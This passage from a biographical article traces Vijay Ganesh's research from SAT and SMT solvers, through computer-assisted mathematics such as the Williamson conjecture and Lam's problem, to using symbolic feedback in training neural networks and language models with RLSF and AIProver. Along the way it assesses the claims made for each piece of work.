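- (x or y) and (not x or y) give y.
- (x or y) and (not x or z) give (y or z).

In the first pair, y occurs in both clauses, so the two copies merge and the result is shorter than either clause. Shorter clauses rule out more assignments, so a formula with many such pairs should give a solver more useful clauses to learn.

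Ganesh writes in his CV that these two properties "empirically explain" why solvers are efficient, a stronger claim than the group made in its 2021 paper. He ultimately wants to prove a bound on running time, such as 2^k × n², where n is the size of the formula and k measures its structure. Such a bound would guarantee reasonable running times for large formulas as long as k stayed small. Nobody in the group has proved such a bound for industrial formulas in general.

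They have proved results about what solvers can do in principle. In 2018 Robert Robere, Antonina Kolokolova and Ganesh showed that SMT solvers match, again to within a polynomial factor, a form of resolution in which the theory solver may add clauses such as "if g(a) = c, then f(g(a)) = f(c)". Ganesh reports a similar match between SAT solvers and a version of resolution built around merges. Real solvers still have to find such proofs with imperfect heuristics.

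*An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* comes closer to real solvers, because its proof covers a specific heuristic, the version of VSIDS used in the first MiniSat. The proof also works for a simpler rule that moves the variables of each new clause to the front of a queue. The two rules are equivalent if VSIDS scores at least halve after every conflict. A variable's older points then add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so a variable in the newest clause always comes first.

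Ganesh's 2020 chapter with Moshe Vardi brought the question to a wider audience of theorists. It appeared in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, a book edited by Tim Roughgarden.

### MathCheck and the Williamson conjecture

Mathematicians have conjectured that certain kinds of object exist in every size. A SAT solver can search for such an object one size at a time, but it uses no mathematics beyond the clauses it receives. A computer algebra system (CAS), which manipulates mathematical expressions exactly, has more mathematics built in but is poor at searching. Ed Zulkoski, Ganesh and Czarnecki combined the two in MathCheck, which they presented in 2015. Curtis Bright and Ilias Kotsireas then became Ganesh's main partners on the project.

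Their best-known example is the Williamson conjecture, which concerns Hadamard matrices. These are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. In 1944 John Williamson found a way to build one with 4n rows from four n × n grids, A, B, C and D. Each small grid is symmetric, and each of its rows is the row above shifted by one place, so the first row determines the rest. The four must also satisfy

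A² + B² + C² + D² = 4nI

where I is the grid with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For n = 3, the first rows (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) work. The conjecture was that suitable grids exist for every n.

For n = 35, symmetry leaves 18 free entries in each first row, or 72 in all. That makes about 4.7 × 10^21 combinations. But the equation has a useful consequence: if you add up each first row and square the four sums, the squares must total 4n. In the example for n = 3 they are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which make 12. For n = 35 the total must be 140, and since each sum is odd, there are only three possibilities:

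- 121 + 9 + 9 + 1
- 81 + 49 + 9 + 1
- 81 + 25 + 25 + 9

A SAT solver would have difficulty deriving this from clauses about single entries, but a CAS can list the possibilities at once and split the search accordingly.

Mathematical facts can also prune the search while it runs. When n = 5, for example, the squares of the row sums must total 20. If the solver fills the first row of A with five 1s, that row's sum squared is 25, so no choice of B, C and D can work. A new clause requiring at least one entry of the row to change rules out all 512 ways of filling in the other three grids. Fourier analysis provides more tests of this kind, one for each frequency in the row. Ganesh had experimented with solvers that accept such outside code in Lynx, a project from 2011 and 2012.

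Dragomir Đoković had already disproved the conjecture in 1993, when his computer search found that no suitable grids exist for n = 35. Ganesh credits MathCheck with showing that this counterexample is the smallest, "thus settling a problem that had been open since 1944". That overstates the result, because the conjecture had been settled for more than 20 years and the remaining question was whether it failed for any smaller n.

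To show that n = 35 fails, a computer has to rule out every combination, and a bug in the program could make it miss a solution. The result that no smaller n fails is easier to check, because it needs only one working set of grids for each n from 1 to 34, and anyone can verify a set by multiplying the grids out. Đoković later worked with Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh on related matrices.

Lam's problem is whether a projective plane of order ten exists. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. Clement Lam and his colleagues concluded in 1989, after very long computer searches, that none exists. Bright, Ganesh and three co-authors repeated the work with SAT solvers, mainly because the earlier searches could have contained a hidden bug, and published their result in 2021. Their solvers also produced certificates,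 in this case proofs of unsatisfiability that a separate program can check.

The group later applied the method to a problem from quantum physics. The task is to label directions in space with 0 or 1 so that exactly one of any three mutually perpendicular directions gets a 1, and no two perpendicular directions both get a 1. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker showed in 1967 that this is impossible for some finite sets of directions. When the group took up the problem, the smallest known such set had 31 directions. In 2024 Zhengyu Li, Bright and Ganesh published a proof that any such set must have at least 24 directions.

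### String solvers

Ganesh also continued the work on text that he had begun with HAMPI, which handled only strings up to a fixed length. In 2013 he built the first Z3str solver with Yunhui Zheng and Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue University. It removed that limit and added string constraints to Microsoft's Z3. Z3str2 followed in 2015 and Z3str3 in 2017, when Microsoft made it an official part of Z3. Z3str4, from 2021, chooses among several solving methods. Ganesh reports a 2017 proof that string equations become undecidable once they also involve lengths and conversion between strings and integers, so no version can succeed on every input.

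### Roles, awards and students

Waterloo gave Ganesh tenure in July 2018. From March 2021 to April 2023 he was co-director of the Waterloo Artificial Intelligence Institute. His work there included connecting researchers with companies, developing online courses and contributing to government policy on AI. He also helped organise a semester on satisfiability at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science, from January to May 2021, and returned in 2023 for a reunion workshop.

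In 2016 he received an Early Researcher Award from the province of Ontario, worth about US$111,000, for combining machine learning and deduction in security solvers. In 2022 he won Waterloo's Engineering Research Excellence Award in the associate professor category. His CV describes it as the engineering faculty's highest research award.

Ganesh counts 10 doctoral and 22 master's graduates he has supervised or co-supervised since 2011, a few of them at other universities. Bright, his doctoral student and then postdoctoral fellow, became an assistant professor at the University of Windsor. Liang joined Google. Murphy Berzish, who worked on Z3str3, and Saeed Nejati, who used SAT solvers to attack cryptographic functions, both went to Amazon, which had funded Ganesh's work on string solvers. Zulkoski went to Quantstamp, a blockchain security company that Ganesh had advised since 2017.

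## How did the work turn toward AI, and what does Ganesh say it is for?

MapleSAT used machine learning to make a logical solver faster. From 2020, Ganesh's group also used solvers to correct what a machine-learning system had learned. In Georgia Tech's *Award-winning Software Tool Uses Innovative Approach* (2024), Ganesh described these two directions as using machine learning "to make automated reasoning more efficient" and "using automated reasoning to analyze, test, and improve ML models".

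### Correcting a learner with counterexamples

An early example of the second direction was Logic Guided Machine Learning. In *LGML*, Scott, Panju and Ganesh (2020) set out to learn a formula from data and a known fact about the answer. One of their examples was the formula for the longest side of a right-angled triangle. Someone who has never heard of Pythagoras's theorem may still know that this side is shorter than the other two combined.

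Suppose the data contain two triangles, with sides 3, 4, 5 and 6, 8, 10. If a and b are the shorter sides, the formula 5b/4 gives the right answer for both. An SMT solver can then look for a triangle where the formula contradicts the known fact. If the shorter sides range from 1 to 8, the worst case is a = 1 and b = 8, where the formula gives 10 but the two sides add up to 9. Someone then has to supply the true length, about 8.06, and the learner looks for a formula that fits all three triangles.

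LGML repeats this until the solver proves that no violation above a tiny tolerance remains. To find the worst violation, it doubles the size of violation it searches for until the solver finds none, then narrows the range. Scott and colleagues took inspiration from abstraction refinement, the method STP used for arrays. STP restores a constraint that a false solution violates, and LGML similarly adds a data point that the formula gets wrong.

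They tested it on the sine function. Since the slope of sine is cosine, and sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1, the solver could check whether the square of the learned function plus the square of its slope always equaled 1. Cosine and the constant 1 also pass this check, so the learner still needed data to identify sine.

After 30 rounds, LGML had used 32 data points and had a typical error of 0.037 on 10,000 test points. An ordinary neural network did worse even with 100,000 data points. But that network didn't have the extra fact or the points chosen by the solver, and the test was easy because the function had only one variable.

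*Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms* (2020), by Dhananjay Ashok, Ganesh and others, pointed out two practical weaknesses in LGML. The questions given to the solver can be very hard, and someone must supply the correct answer for any point the solver picks. For an unknown law of physics, that could require a new experiment every round. The newer method instead used known facts to score candidate formulas and to generate extra training data.

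In 2022 Ganesh, Sanjit Seshia and Somesh Jha published a survey, *Machine Learning and Logic: A New Frontier in Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared in a journal issue in memory of the Turing Award winner Edmund Clarke. Clarke and Jha, with others, had written the 2000 paper on abstraction refinement that inspired LGML. Also in 2022, Ganesh helped organise a Dagstuhl seminar on machine learning and logic.

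### A solver inside a neural network

LGML kept the learner and the solver separate. *Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which Ganesh co-wrote, made the solver a layer of the neural network. In one task, the network adds two handwritten digits. The ordinary layers convert the image of each digit into bits, and the solver layer, SMTLayer, applies the rule of addition. The training examples give only the sum, so nobody has to label the individual digits.

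Training is difficult. A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each of its numbers would affect the error. Most small changes don't change a solver's answer, so this calculation gives zero and the network learns nothing. Fredrikson and colleagues used the solver's reasoning to supply the missing information.

Suppose the images show 3 and 5, but the network reads them as 3 and 4, or 0011 and 0100 in bits. The solver returns 7, but the correct sum is 8. SMTLayer then has the solver find a small set of bits that make 8 impossible. The last bit of each number is enough, because one is 1 and the other is 0, so the sum must be odd. Training pushes the network to change those two bits and leaves the other six alone. Only the second number was wrong, so a single example can also push the network to change a correct bit, and it needs many examples to correct for this.

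The table gives the percentage of test problems that each network answered correctly:

| Task | Ordinary network | With SMTLayer |
|---|---|---|
| Digit addition, after training only on pairs of equal digits | 10.0 | 98.1 |
| Digit addition, after training on all pairs | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Equations in pictures, one symbol at a time | 24.1 | 98.2 |
| Equations in pictures, whole image at once | 25.4 | 25.4 |
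| Finding the liar among three speakers | 54.2 | 86.1 |
| Sudoku with handwritten digits, full training set | 0.0 | 79.1 |

SMTLayer helped most when the training data left out combinations that appeared in the test. When the training data included every pair of digits, it made almost no difference. It also did not help when the network received a whole equation at once, because the network then learned which digits tended to occur together in training.

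The method took about 75 seconds for each pass through the addition data, compared with 7 for the ordinary network. It also required someone to write down the rules. SATNet, a rival system that had to learn the rules of Sudoku, solved 63.2% of the puzzles.

The final version of *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2023. By then Ganesh had moved to Georgia Tech.

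### Georgia Tech and Z3-alpha

His group also continued to use machine learning to improve solvers. Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning for SMT* describes several of the group's tools. MachSMT (2021) predicts which solver will do best on a given formula, and BanditFuzz (2021) looks for formulas on which solvers are unusually slow. Goose (2022) combines the two directions by using learning to choose among solvers that check neural networks.

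The most successful of these tools is Z3-alpha, which Ganesh built with John Lu, a doctoral student at Waterloo. When Ganesh designed STP, he decided the order of its steps himself. Microsoft's Z3 has many more steps to choose from. A Z3 strategy specifies which steps to use, in what order and with what settings, and the best strategy depends on the kind of formula.

Z3-alpha finds strategies with Monte Carlo tree search. It builds each strategy one step at a time and tests it on sample formulas. In later attempts, it favors partial strategies that led to good results, but it still returns to ones it has rarely tried.

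Each trial requires running the solver, so the search can take a long time. In *Layered and Staged Monte Carlo Tree Search for SMT Strategy Synthesis* (2024), Lu, Ganesh and four co-authors reduced the work by turning some side tasks into separate, smaller searches and by splitting the main search into stages so that later stages could reuse earlier results.

Z3-alpha won several categories at SMT-COMP in 2024 and first prizes again in 2025. Its wins included categories for formulas that multiply unknown integers or real numbers. No algorithm can decide every such formula over the integers, so the choice of strategy matters a lot.

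According to Georgia Tech, Ganesh considers this one of the first successful uses of machine learning to create SMT strategies. The paper claims, more narrowly, that Z3-alpha was the first to do it with Monte Carlo tree search. It also compares Z3-alpha with FastSMT, an existing tool for the same job.

In March 2025 Ganesh became an associate director of Georgia Tech's Institute for Data Engineering and Science (IDEaS). Georgia Tech still listed him in that role in August 2026. In June 2025 he co-founded a centre for mathematical AI at the Fields Institute in Toronto, and he sits on its steering committee.

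### RLSF: marking the mistakes

At Georgia Tech, Ganesh's work in the second direction turned to large language models. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, and another model learns to predict their preferences and then scores each new answer. A single score doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong, and the scoring model can also make mistakes.

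Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, replaced the second model with a reasoning tool. RLSF stands for reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback, and it works like this:

1. The language model writes an answer in a formal language, such as a C++ program.
2. A tool, such as a compiler, checks the answer and produces a certificate that locates any errors.
3. A reward function turns the certificate into a separate reward for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
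4. The training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model.

If the compiler finds an error in line 7 of a ten-line program, the tokens in that line can get a lower reward than the rest. The reward also depends on how many tests the program passes.

Jha, Ganesh and their colleagues traced the idea to LRB, the branching heuristic in MapleSAT. Ganesh had also worked with Jha and Prithwish Jana on CoTran, a code translator that learned from a compiler and from symbolic execution, the technique behind EXE.

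The certificates are more precise than a single score, but they can still point to the wrong place. If a program uses a variable without declaring it, the compiler reports the line that uses the variable, although the missing declaration belongs further up.

Jha and colleagues tested RLSF on five tasks. In the last one, the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The gains below are in percentage points:

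| Task | Model trained with RLSF | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning pseudo-code into C++ that passes all tests | CodeGemma-2b | Same model with ordinary fine-tuning | 31.4 |
| Turning pseudo-code into C++ that passes all tests | CodeGemma-2b | GPT-3.5 | 17.0 |
| Generating a molecule | Galactica-1.3b | GPT-4 | 5.5 |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | Galactica-1.3b | GPT-4 | 19.4 |
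| Working backwards from a product to its ingredients | Galactica-1.3b | GPT-4 | 33.7 |
| Game of 24 | Llama2-7b | Traditional methods | 25 |
| Game of 24 | Llama2-7b | GPT-3.5 | 7 |

The first row is better evidence for RLSF than the comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because it compares two ways of training the same model. The GPT comparisons are the basis for the headline claim that small models can beat ones 25 to 1,000 times larger, but the small models were trained for these particular tasks, and both GPT models are now several generations old.

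Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is correct. Jha and colleagues used tests because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program does what its description asks.

### AIProver: the right theorem

A proof checker such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee than a set of tests. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies RLSF to auto-formalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a language that such a checker can verify. The system, released in October 2026 with Ganesh as last author, translates both theorems and proofs into Lean.

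Jana and colleagues stress that Lean can check whether a formal proof establishes the formal theorem, but not whether that theorem matches the original text. If the original theorem is that n + 0 = n for every number n, and the model writes 3 + 0 = 3, Lean will accept a proof of that even though it covers only one case.

The training reward therefore depends on the theorem as well as the proof:

| | Theorem does not match | Theorem is weaker or stronger | Theorem matches |
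|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Finished proof | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

An unfinished proof of the right theorem scores 0.50, higher than the 0.30 for a finished proof of the wrong one. A file that Lean rejects scores 0.05. The top score depends on length, because very short proofs tend to rely on heavy automation and very long ones tend to include unnecessary steps, which makes both hard to read.

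These partial rewards matter because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose four attempts earn 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. Their average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. If only a complete solution counted, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

AIProver's version of RLSF gives the final file one score and applies it to every token the model wrote in that attempt, so it no longer provides the token-by-token feedback that set the 2024 method apart. AIProver now uses the certificates to improve the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls when it stops. A coding agent reads the certificates and rewrites the harness, and AIProver tests the new version on 300 problems.

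AIProver records failed harnesses so that the coding agent can avoid repeating them. Jana and colleagues compare this to clause learning in SAT solvers. The comparison is loose, because a learned clause follows logically from the formula, whereas a failed harness shows only that one design scored badly in a noisy test.

They started from Leanstral-1.5, a model from the French company Mistral whose weights anyone can download, and tested the result on 771 problems. A system solved a problem if at least one of four attempts stated the right theorem and gave a complete proof. Numina-Lean-Agent is a rival Lean tool, and the figures are percentages:

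| Main system | On its own | With Numina-Lean-Agent | With AIProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral-1.5 | 15.7 | – | 36.7 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 34.1 | 44.5 | 62.4 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.9 | 72.5 | 79.8 |

The improved harness alone raised Leanstral's score from 15.7% to 22.6%. Further training and changes to the harness brought it to 36.7%, still below Claude Code on its own.

The rise from 41.9% to 79.8% overstates AIProver's advantage, because Claude Code on its own had no Lean checker to test its drafts. Numina-Lean-Agent provided one, and AIProver with Claude Code beat it by 7.3 points, at a cost of $1.55 per attempt against $2.03. Most of that lead came from algebra and number theory. The two were almost level on logic and the foundations of mathematics, at 70.7% and 70.1%.

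### How does AIProver check the theorem?

During training, each problem comes with a correct Lean version of the theorem. AIProver tries to prove the model's theorem from the correct one, and then the correct one from the model's. If both attempts succeed, it counts the two as equivalent. If only one succeeds, the model's theorem is weaker or stronger than the correct one and earns partial credit.

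This check can wrongly match two different theorems. Lean can prove both 3 + 0 = 3 and the general statement without help, so each seems to follow from the other. Jana and colleagues therefore also test whether Lean can prove either theorem without the other, and usually reject the match if it can.

The test problems have no correct Lean version to compare with. Of these problems, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof checker. For these, two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each compare the Lean theorem with the Mizar original and with the English text, and all four comparisons must succeed. The other 71 come from a textbook and have only the English text, so they get two comparisons.

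Such judges can be wrong. When the team prepared its training data, it had another language model judge 70 theorems whose conclusion was simply "True", and the model accepted ten as faithful translations.

The English texts also make the test easier than real research papers would. Claude wrote them from the formal Mizar proofs, with instructions to include enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the proof, whereas mathematicians often leave assumptions unstated.

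The score also doesn't measure whether the Lean proof follows the original argument. The system could prove the right theorem in a different way, which would hide any mistake in the proof it was supposed to translate. Jana and colleagues left this out because they know of no reliable way to check it.

### Ganesh on trustworthy AI

In his CV, Ganesh says he combines language models and solvers "with the goal of making LLMs more logically resilient and trustworthy". His short biography mentions "the use of solvers aimed at making AI more trustworthy, secure, and robust". In 2024 he told Georgia Tech that SMT solvers are "like a Swiss Army Knife" for software engineering and trustworthy AI.

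He doesn't define "trustworthy" in these statements. In his projects it has the fairly narrow meaning that an AI system's output should satisfy a stated rule, and that a tool should be able to show where it doesn't. Someone still has to state the right rule, just as someone has to state the right theorem for AIProver.

His recent talks have mostly been about research methods. In 2024 he spoke at MIT and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on "Scientific Discovery via Logic and Machine Learning", and at the University of Illinois on "From Solvers to LLMs". His CV lists talks through November 2024, and none of their titles is about AI risk or regulation.

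Ganesh has some connections to policy. He has been a fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo since October 2022, and he joined an AI task force at Georgia Tech's College of Computing in 2024. His work at the Waterloo AI Institute also included government policy. His Balsillie profile covers only his research and awards, and his CV doesn't say what policies he supported, so these posts are not evidence of his views on how governments should regulate AI or how dangerous it might become.
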